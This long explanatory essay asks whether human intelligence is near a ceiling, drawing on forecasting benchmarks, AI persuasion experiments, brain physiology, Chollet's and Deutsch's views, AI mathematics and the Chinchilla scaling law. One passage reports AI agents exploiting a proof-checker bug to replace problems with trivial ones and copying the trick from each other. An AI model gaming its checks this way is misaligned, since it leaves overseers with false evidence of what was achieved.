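Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people are already close to the limit in some important tasks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that machines far outperform people at chess mainly because of speed, which matters in relatively few real-world tasks. They say many other tasks, including forecasting and persuasion, have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that remains because the events themselves are partly random. They predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical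 events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams and use simple software.

The idea of irreducible error is easiest to see with the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy. The score for a question is $(q - x)^2$, where $q$ is the forecast probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's actual probability is $p$, given everything anyone could know at the time, the average score is

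$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term is the lowest expected score any forecaster can achieve, which is 0.16 if $p$ is 0.8. The second term is the forecaster's error. In this case, a forecast of 0.7 adds 0.01.

In practice, nobody observes $p$. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which people and LLMs forecast events that have not happened yet, so the answers can't be in the training data. In October 2025, the institute reported a score of about 0.081 for superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best LLM. You would expect a score of 0.081 if every event had a probability of either 9% or 91% and the superforecasters knew which, in which case there would be no room for improvement. But they could also get that score by making substantial mistakes about events that are much more predictable. You can't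 determine which is true from the score alone.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, reports that LLMs have passed the median member of the public on this test but still trail superforecasters by about 20%, or roughly a year of progress. The institute's latest projection in that essay is that LLMs will match superforecasters in mid-2027.

Specialised systems may already match professional forecasters, though one estimate still puts them behind. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes programs that guide an ordinary LLM through a long research process before it gives a probability. The forecasting site Metaculus found that this kind of help improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Alexander uses that finding to estimate that the best systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's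 scale in July 2026, against 36 for its professional forecasters. At the current rate of 0.9 points a month, they would close the gap in about six months.

People and AI systems also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about 50 questions. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third. When Alexander wrote, Preseen's system was 40th in the unfinished summer tournament, and forecasters on the site put the chance of an AI winning it at 15%. An AI system has reportedly won a Cup since then. Luck matters a lot over 50 questions, as Preseen's drop suggests, so a single win is weak evidence of greater skill. Alexander concluded that the best people and the best systems were too close to tell apart, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere.

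A tie would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not get far ahead. The tests also cover more than geopolitics, and the Cup ranks individuals, while the prediction is mainly about teams. AI systems can make a lot of money on prediction markets without being more accurate than the best people. A founder told Alexander that his system had turned \$35 into \$2 million in seven months, but such a system can look for mistakes in hundreds of markets every week, which a person can't do.

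The progress of AI systems after they match the best people will be much better evidence. If they stop improving at about that level, irreducible error would be a good explanation, but if they keep improving, people were not near the limit. Alexander expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two. A plateau would still need careful interpretation, because a long period without progress can end suddenly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of predicting the shapes of proteins, where the methods in use kept accuracy at about 40% until DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

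### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Much of the best evidence is on the related question of whether AI can change people's opinions more effectively than skilled people can.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three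 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
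| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI slowed to human speed | about 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average, so even the best of them had not reached the limit of persuasion in this kind of conversation.

Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, this number was closely related to how persuasive they were. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the two kinds were about equally persuasive.

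This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human abilities, since the AI seems to have won through speed rather than a better understanding of its audience. But they expected speed to be irrelevant in most areas, and here it was decisive. A team of debaters with software for finding and pasting in prepared facts might do much better, and that would be closer to the comparison they had in mind.

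The benefit of speed is limited because the participant has to read the messages. At 294 words per message and 6.5 messages per conversation, the AI sent about 1,900 words, which a typical adult would need about eight minutes to read. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, so a typical adult could not read three times as much in that time. Other improvements might still be possible, but larger models may not be the main one. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), an earlier large study found that the amount of factual content mattered more than model size or tailoring messages to the individual.

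In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a company that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group's, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Neither kind of experiment tests the exact prediction. People lose nothing by changing their opinion on a policy, and they often give small sums to charity willingly. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor raised this objection to an earlier test, in which an AI tried to get people to give up a £20 bonus. An experiment on serious self-harm or financial ruin would be unethical, so the strict version of their prediction may never be tested in a controlled experiment. But they based it on the view that people are generally close to the limit of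 persuasive ability, which is now harder to believe.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An AI that is much more persuasive than people in a single conversation may therefore have only slightly more lasting influence.

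### Work that has to wait for experiments

Some tasks have a minimum completion time, regardless of how good the result can be. Suppose a project needs 20 successful tests, each takes 30 days, and each depends on the result of the one before. Nobody can finish in less than 600 days, however intelligent they are. A less capable team that also ran 80 unsuccessful tests, one at a time, would need 3,000 days, so perfect judgement would make the project at most five times as fast.

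Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, builds a model on this idea. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, represents intelligence by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With probability $\beta$, an agent picks the most useful idea available to test. Otherwise, it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction $r$ of the ideas are useful. Its chance of picking a useful idea is

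$$\pi = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

Suppose 1% of the ideas are useful. An agent with $\beta = 0.1$ picks a useful one 10.9% of the time, so it needs about nine tests for each success. An agent with $\beta = 0.9$ succeeds 90.1% of the time. In the example above, the first agent would take about 5,500 days and the second 666. However rare useful ideas become, the second agent is never more than nine times as fast, because the ratio of their success rates approaches $0.9/0.1$. Luuk's simulations stayed within this limit. In those simulations, an agent with perfect judgement needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, but only 9.4 when each took one unit, as it might for software.

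The minimum of 600 days is sound if the assumptions hold, but the ninefold cap comes mostly from how the model defines intelligence. The model assumes that the weaker agent finds the best idea one time in ten, even when the pool contains a billion useless ones. An agent that could only guess at random would have $\beta = 0$, and the ratio would then grow without limit as useful ideas became rarer. Real researchers are probably between these two cases. A chemist does much better than chance at choosing which molecules to test, but that advantage probably weakens as the search gets harder.

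In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence". He borrows the idea from economics, and it means how much an extra unit of intelligence adds when other inputs stay the same. Particle physics, for example, has plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and he isn't sure that a superintelligence would change that. He still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, a tenfold speedup that would be extraordinary but would still take years.

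Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, is more sceptical. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026), he uses the atomic bomb as an example. Los Alamos, where many of the world's best physicists designed the bomb, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost \$2 billion, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein. The project would therefore have cost only 4% less if the thinking had been free. About 80% of the money went on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

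The figure shows that brilliant scientists need factories, but it is weaker evidence about the value of intelligence than it seems. Scientists and engineers also designed the plants, so not all the thinking happened at Los Alamos. Better ideas can also make a factory much cheaper. The project separated much of its uranium by forcing gas through porous barriers, which used enormous amounts of electricity. It had tried spinning the gas in centrifuges but gave up on them. Engineers later built centrifuges that used a small fraction of the energy. Solving that problem in 1942 could have saved far more than the budget of Los Alamos, although building and testing the machines would still have taken time.

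Narayanan makes a related argument about AI products. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra describes his view that a self-driving car has to fail on real roads before developers can learn from its failures, and that people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that such limits on the speed of progress are strict.

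These limits may not be strict, because tests that seem to need a sequence can sometimes run at the same time. Suppose one of 1,024 samples is contaminated, and a test on any mixture of samples takes 30 days. The obvious method is to test half of them together, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on, which takes ten rounds, or 300 days. Alternatively, you could number the samples in binary, using ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures. The first contains every sample whose first digit is 1, the second every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. All ten tests can start on the same day, and after 30 days their combined results give the number of the contaminated sample. This plan uses the same number of tests but takes 90% less time.

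A quicker test can also replace a slow one. According to Mukunda, the Wright brothers tried as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, which was much faster than building 200 gliders. Simulations can also replace slow tests where scientists understand the system well enough to trust the results. Doctors can sometimes measure an early sign of success instead of waiting for the final outcome. The US Food and Drug Administration approved several HIV drugs more quickly by relying on the amount of virus in patients' blood, before anyone knew how long the patients would live. But researchers first have to show that the early sign predicts the outcome, which usually takes at least one set of slow trials.

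Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Vaccines had typically taken years to develop, and overlapping the stages of testing and manufacturing helped reduce this to eleven months. A much more intelligent designer could have saved at most a few days of design work. To save months, it would have needed a reliable way to predict the trial results or a faster way to run the trials.

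## Whether human intelligence is close to the limit

Machines' results in chess, Go and short persuasive conversations show that the best people were some way below the best possible performance. General intelligence has no agreed score, so nobody can measure in the same way how far people are from its limit. But biologists know a lot about why human brains aren't larger or faster, which helps in judging whether machines would face a limit at about the same level.

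### What limits a brain

A human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and contains 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the science writer Douglas Fox writes that the brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest. A resting adult uses roughly 80 to 100 watts, so the brain uses 16 to 20 watts.

A large brain is hard for an animal to feed. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20 to 40 billion neurons, use about 9% of their calories to run them, and may have to forage for eight hours a day. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel believes that our ancestors could feed more neurons only because they learned to cook, which makes food easier to digest. A larger brain would also need a larger skull, and a baby's head is already a tight fit in the birth canal.

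Even with more food and easier births, wiring would still be a problem. Neurons send signals along fibres called axons. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres per second and the slowest at about 1, so a signal takes between 1.5 and 150 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain. Thicker axons are faster, but doubling an axon's speed takes about four times the width and four times the energy. Thicker axons also push neurons further apart, so signals have further to travel.

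Evolution could make neurons smaller and pack them closer together, and primates have already benefited from this. A rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to hold the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, because larger rodent brains have larger neurons. But Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calculated that axons can't get much thinner than the thinnest in the human brain. An axon fires when ion channels, tiny valves in its wall, let charged atoms through. Heat makes them open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference, but in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire over 100 times a second.

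Laughlin doubts that brains have a hard limit like the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns, with each improvement requiring more resources than the last.

A machine doesn't have to be born or find its own food, and a light signal can cross a 300-metre data centre over a thousand times faster than the fastest nerve signal crosses a brain. Chip designers have trouble with noise in small components, but they can change the design. In the original 2011 version of *The Limits of Intelligence*, in Scientific American, Fox expected stray boron atoms to make transistors unpredictable at about 10 nanometres. Manufacturers have since reduced the problem with fin-shaped transistors that need little or no boron in the part that switches. Evolution can't start again like this, because it has to modify the parts an animal already has.

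Fox also reports a better argument for a general limit. The brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look very different, but the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth says that their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory have the same basic arrangement. If evolution repeatedly produced the same design, that design may be hard to improve. However, evolution has only produced brains made of neurons, and a machine built differently might do better. Birds, bats and insects all fly by flapping their wings, but jets with fixed wings are much faster.

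Brains use energy efficiently. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match what a brain does, with a plausible range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$. An H100 chip matches the central estimate but draws 700 watts, while a brain uses about 20, so a brain would be about 35 times as efficient. But a machine can use far more than 20 watts. A gigawatt can run 1.4 million H100s, which would match between 14,000 and 140 million brains, although they would still need the right software.

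### Advantages of digital systems

Some of the differences between brains and computers are easy to put in numbers:

| | Human brain | Digital hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | about 1 to 100 metres per second | up to 300 million metres per second |
| Switching rate | up to a few hundred times a second | 1.83 billion times a second in an H100 |
| Rate of sending information to others | about 39 bits per second in speech | 100 billion bits per second on one fast link |

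Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems, all of which grow as computers improve. AI systems can take in and produce information faster, process it faster, and hold more of it in memory. They can also move to new hardware, make exact copies of themselves, and share what they have learned.

The last two have no close equivalent in people. Training a surgeon takes more than ten years, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. A developer only has to train a model once. The fast link in the table could transmit a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters in under three minutes. Transmitting the same model at the speed of speech would take about 13,000 years.

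Copies of a model can also learn together. Each copy works through different examples and calculates how to adjust every parameter. Software then averages the adjustments and applies the result to all the copies, so each one benefits from examples that only the others saw. Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of someone else's actions may not contain enough information to learn how to make the decisions behind them.

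A slow connection to the world may also have benefits. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, that people form deep models and abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that can exchange raw data may never need to form them. Training on human writing seems to give models some of our abstractions, but it's unclear whether that is enough.

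From these advantages, Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if you count groups of AI systems. They estimate that effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Even if every individual system got stuck at human level, six more years of that growth would let developers run a million copies for each one running today, if they used all of it to run more copies.

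How much a million copies could add depends on the work. If 10% of a project must be done in sequence, extra workers can make it at most ten times faster. Copies may also share blind spots. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 equally accurate copies all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60% of the time.

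Fast sharing can also spread bad habits. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A group like this would need a good way to catch errors before its size gave it much of an advantage.

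### How long machines spent in the human range

If human intelligence were close to a general limit, you might expect machines to slow down as they approached the level of the best people. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and future of AI, estimated how long machines took to go from beginner level to the level of the best people at several tasks. Chess took about 49 years and Go more than 30. In ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs, machines took about three years to go from matching an untrained person to matching a trained one.

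Machines didn't stop at the human level in any of these tasks. The programs that beat the world champions at chess and Go soon had much stronger successors. But machines took decades to go from beginner to champion at these games, which is evidence against another common idea, that the range of human ability is so narrow that machines will pass through it almost at once.

These tasks are not a random sample, because researchers can only record a crossing time after a machine has finished crossing. The list therefore leaves out any task on which progress has stalled below the best people. The times also depend on money, computer speed and who represents the human level. In ImageNet, the trained human standard came mainly from one researcher, who practised on the images and got about 5% of them wrong. The data are still good evidence that some human abilities are far from the limit. But the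 times vary more than tenfold, so they are little help in predicting how quickly a machine would cross the range in general intelligence.

### Chollet's view of intelligence as an efficiency

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, defines intelligence in a way that makes the human level look much closer to the limit. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several weights, his formula is the average over many tasks of

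$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system practised on. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten practice games and the other after a thousand, the first is more intelligent.

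This kind of efficiency has a maximum. For example, finding a number between 1 and 1,000 with yes-or-no questions takes at most ten questions if each one halves the range. A player who needs twelve is close to the optimum, and no amount of intelligence will reduce the questions needed to three.

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a later post in which Chollet applies this idea to AI. Chollet writes that raising intelligence is more like "making the ball rounder" than making a tower taller, because a nearly spherical ball can only get slightly rounder. He adds that people can get most of a machine's advantages in speed, memory and recall from external tools. Towell takes him to mean that people are already close to the optimum, though Chollet doesn't quantify how close in the quoted passage.

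People learn language from much less data than LLMs do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while a large model may train on 10 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times as many. But this only shows that people learn more efficiently than today's LLMs, and both could be far from the best possible learner.

Towell also points to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to test learning from a few examples. Towell writes that people score about 85% and AI systems score much less, but that comparison is out of date for the original puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on them. By Chollet's argument, though, a high score could come from training data rather than efficient learning, so the result doesn't settle how AI systems compare with people.

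A 1978 experiment suggests that people can be far from the optimum even on a short problem. Researchers asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If the test detects every real case, 1,000 people would produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the chance is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and 27 said 95%. Later studies found that people do much better when the question gives numbers of patients instead of percentages, so part of the problem was the wording, but a reasoner near the optimum shouldn't be so sensitive to wording.

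Chollet's formula can't measure how far human intelligence is from the limit either. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) objects that Chollet states his definition in mathematical notation but proves no theorems about it. Like the Legg-Hutter score, the full version of the formula relies on program lengths that no general method can calculate. Nobody has used it to calculate a human score and compare that score with the maximum.

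Even if people were close to Chollet's optimum, machines could still be far more capable. The ceiling on capability depends on both learning efficiency and the amount of experience, and his definition deliberately leaves out the amount of experience. Two equally efficient learners would have very different abilities if one had studied for 50 years and the other, through its copies, for 50,000.

Chollet's reply that people can use external tools is more convincing about storage than about thought. Towell points out that you can write 500 variables in a notebook but can still consider only about seven at once, so you may miss a pattern that involves all of them. His example is AlphaFold, since a protein's shape depends on the interactions of all its parts. A scientist can reduce this disadvantage by using a computer to find the pattern and then studying a simpler description of it. But AlphaFold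 is itself such a tool, and if people rely on it to find the pattern, its success is hardly evidence that they are near the limit.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, thinks people need not fear being surpassed intellectually. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are "universal explainers", meaning they can understand anything that can be understood.

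Deutsch starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. A brain can do this too, with pen and paper for extra memory. People can also invent explanations and criticise them, and he sees no reason why this process should stop at any particular depth. He thinks claiming that part of the world is forever beyond human reason is no better than claiming that it is magic. A machine could therefore surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both by using computers.

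This depends heavily on unlimited time. Someone working by hand at one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 6,300 years to do the 200 billion operations that a 100-billion-parameter LLM uses to produce one token.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, makes the same objection to arguments from universal computation in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He points out that all computers are equivalent only if you ignore time and memory, which are always limited in practice. He uses this to question whether silicon machines could think as people do. The objection counts equally against the claim that people could keep up with machines.

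Deutsch claims that people can understand the explanation and leave the calculation, such as an LLM's arithmetic, to a computer. But understanding also takes time. A machine that thought like a person at a million times the speed would do a year's thinking in 32 seconds and a century's in under an hour. A person might be able to understand every page it wrote and still never catch up. The same would be true of a company or an army competing with such a machine.

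No current system is a million times faster in this sense, although its components are. LLMs typically write tens or hundreds of tokens a second, while a person speaks two or three words a second. So the millionfold figure indicates what hardware might allow, and the real advantage would depend on how many steps the machine needed for each thought.

Human minds are also probably less general than Deutsch believes. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether people are truly general and calls AGI a flawed way to describe the future of AI. Human vision, for example, is specialised. If you rearranged the pixels of every photograph in the same random way, the images would contain just as much information, but you could no longer recognise a face. A basic neural network that treats all pixels alike would learn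 from the scrambled images as easily as from the originals.

Deutsch could answer that people would eventually notice the pattern and write a program to unscramble the pictures, so his claim about what people can do in principle would still hold. But the network could still be much better at the task, because it would not need to find the pattern first. If Deutsch is right, no truth is permanently beyond people's reach, but his argument places almost no limit on how much more than people a machine could achieve in a given year.

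### Kelly's objection that intelligence has many dimensions

Kelly mainly objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness. He says there is no scientific way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do unaided, but it is worse than us at most other things. He thinks "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, and that AI will produce many new kinds of minds that are different from human minds but not superior to them.

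Ranking minds on a single line causes problems even for writers who do it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses how the inventor Ray Kurzweil treats narrow AI, which performs one function at or above human level. Such a ranking places narrow AI below people because it does so few things, even though it matches or beats them at its one function.

One system can still be better than another on every dimension. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post responding to Kelly, uses the example of a centre fielder in baseball, who needs to run, throw and hit in several ways. The blogger is far worse than any major-league player at all of these, so the players are better however the skills are weighted. According to the post, a superintelligence needn't be like us or improve without limit, as long as it outperforms us.

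Kelly's second argument against this is that every design involves trade-offs. He expects a mind that does everything to be worse at each task than a specialised one. Trade-offs are real, but they apply to systems with the same resources. Suppose a person has 100 points to divide among ten skills and puts 10 into each. A machine with 1,000 points could put 100 into each and be ten times better at everything. A specialist machine with all 1,000 points in one skill would beat it at that skill, but the general machine would still beat the person and could use the specialist as a tool, as an LLM can use a chess program.

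A reader who commented on the Princeton post argued that baseball has a known list of skills but intelligence does not, so you could never confirm that a machine was better than people at all the skills that make up intelligence. In practice, a forecaster can use the tasks that people care about. Machines would also probably overtake people at different times on different tasks, as the Princeton post predicts, so there may be no single date on which machines become more intelligent than people.

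Kelly then asks why anyone believes that intelligence can grow forever. Temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, so he argues that reason probably is too, and asks why humans can't "be at the maximum" or just below it. He is right that nobody has shown intelligence to be limitless, but a finite maximum can still be far above human intelligence. The speed of light, for example, is finite but about 25 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter.

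It would also be a coincidence if the maximum were near the human level. The size of our brains depends on how much food our ancestors could find and how wide a birth canal could be, and neither has any obvious connection to the best possible way of reasoning. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, accepts that intelligence isn't one quantity and that progress can run into bottlenecks. It argues that there is still a clear gap between people and chimpanzees, and that a similar one could open between machines and people. The comparison shows that a large gap is possible between two kinds of brain, but we have to judge whether another is possible above us from the other evidence, such as the brain's physical constraints and the results in chess and Go.

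### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors at Google DeepMind, has proposed a limit called the abstraction barrier, which applies mainly to AI systems trained on human writing. He hypothesizes that these systems can absorb and recombine the concepts people already have, but can't form fundamentally new ones. Lerchner argues that computation alone only manipulates symbols, and that an agent with experience of the world has to connect the symbols to physical reality.

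To illustrate the idea, Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as developers use today, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Isaac Newton, so without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They consider it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

A model trained only on data from before 1680 probably could not produce general relativity, but no person in 1680 could have done it either. Albert Einstein published the theory 228 years after Newton's *Principia*, and he relied on many other people's work and on measurements that nobody could have made in Newton's time. A fairer test would be to ask the model for the next step, such as a law of gravity, and let it request observations. Demis Hassabis has suggested a similar test, using a model whose training data stop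 a few years before general relativity. Even then, a success would need careful checking, because physicists and mathematicians had already published many of the pieces.

Some machines have formed concepts that people didn't give them. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go without human games. In a later study, researchers at Google DeepMind extracted patterns of play from AlphaZero that were absent from human chess games. They showed examples to four grandmasters, who then did better on new positions involving the same ideas. Four players are a small sample, and a chess program has exact rules and unlimited practice. But the study is evidence against the broad claim that computation can't produce new concepts. It doesn't show whether an LLM can do so in a field such as physics, where it has to test its ideas in the real world.

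If the barrier exists, rapid progress on tests could be misleading, because a model might master everything humans know and then improve only in speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues think this could keep each system near human level while large groups of systems continued to improve. A system that learned concepts directly from sensors and experiments might get past the barrier, but it would have to wait for the experiments to run.

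### What AI-produced mathematics shows

Mathematics is a good place to look for evidence because a new proof needs no laboratory. AI produced far more mathematics in 2026 than before. With *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 papers by an unpublished model. Genewein and colleagues also mention an OpenAI proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid with an outside force acting on it, can break down after a finite time. They also list a recent proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

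Many of these results are still unverified. OpenAI has warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web (2026) in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Specialists will need a long time to read hundreds of papers. Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, has reportedly said that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and that mathematicians aren't prepared for this.

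A correct answer may also be less original than it looks. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that this was a misrepresentation. He listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. The literature search was useful, but it wasn't evidence that the model could discover anything new.

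A machine can produce a correct and original proof without crossing the abstraction barrier, because people have usually stated the conjecture and defined the terms. The same applies to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses LLMs to improve programs. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on work from 1969. The method was new, but people chose the problem and how to score it.

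Better evidence against the barrier would be a new concept that mathematicians found useful for other problems. In the early 1830s, Évariste Galois explained why some equations have no solution in terms of roots by studying how their solutions can be rearranged. Mathematicians developed this into the theory of groups, which they now use throughout the subject. They took decades to recognise how valuable the idea was, so the manuscripts of 2026 could contain a similar concept that no one has noticed yet.

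## What scaling laws and benchmark trends can show

Forecasters who can't calculate the upper limit of machine intelligence can still extrapolate from AI's progress so far. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training text and compute. Benchmark trends follow test scores over time. Both help predict how good the next model will be, but estimating the upper limit requires extrapolating much further.

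### The Chinchilla law

In the early years of LLMs, developers had to guess how to divide their compute between a larger model and more training text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, worked out an answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the losses:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

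$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited training. The constant, 1.69, is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text.

DeepMind then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher and beat it on a wide range of tests. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of $1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163$, or about 1.94. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text would take a hundred times the compute and lower the loss to about 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in compute would lower it to about 1.75. Each hundredfold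 increase roughly halves the gap to 1.69.

DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens of text per parameter, and developers now often use far more. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the 20-to-1 ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run, which matters when millions of people use it. The coefficients in Chinchilla's scaling law also depend on the text and methods DeepMind used in 2022, so they can't predict the loss of a 2026 model.

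### What the irreducible loss measures

Some text is impossible to predict exactly. Someone who reads "My sister's name is" can guess that common names are more likely, but can't know which name comes next. So even a perfect predictor would have some average loss. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the constant in their formula as the entropy, or average unpredictability, of natural text.

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the actual next token, a loss of 1.81 to 16%, and a loss of 1.69 to 18%. These small differences multiply over a long text. Over 1,000 tokens, the model with a loss of 1.81 would give the actual text a probability about $10^{53}$ times as high as Chinchilla would.

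This floor on prediction error does not limit capability, because a model could learn to solve most of the hard problems in its training text with almost no change in its average loss. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and a new model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 99%. The loss on each of those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.01, but the average loss over all the text falls by less than 0.0005.

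Predicting people is also a different task from outperforming them. The best predictor of a beginner's chess games would have to predict the blunders, but a developer can train the same network to win instead. Carlini mentions research in which LLMs trained on weak players' games learned to play better than in any of the games they had seen, even without this extra training.

The floor also depends on how much context the model has. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the floor into a part that more context could remove and a part that would remain. For example, a model can easily predict the sister's name if it appears earlier in the text. A larger model or more training text changes neither part.

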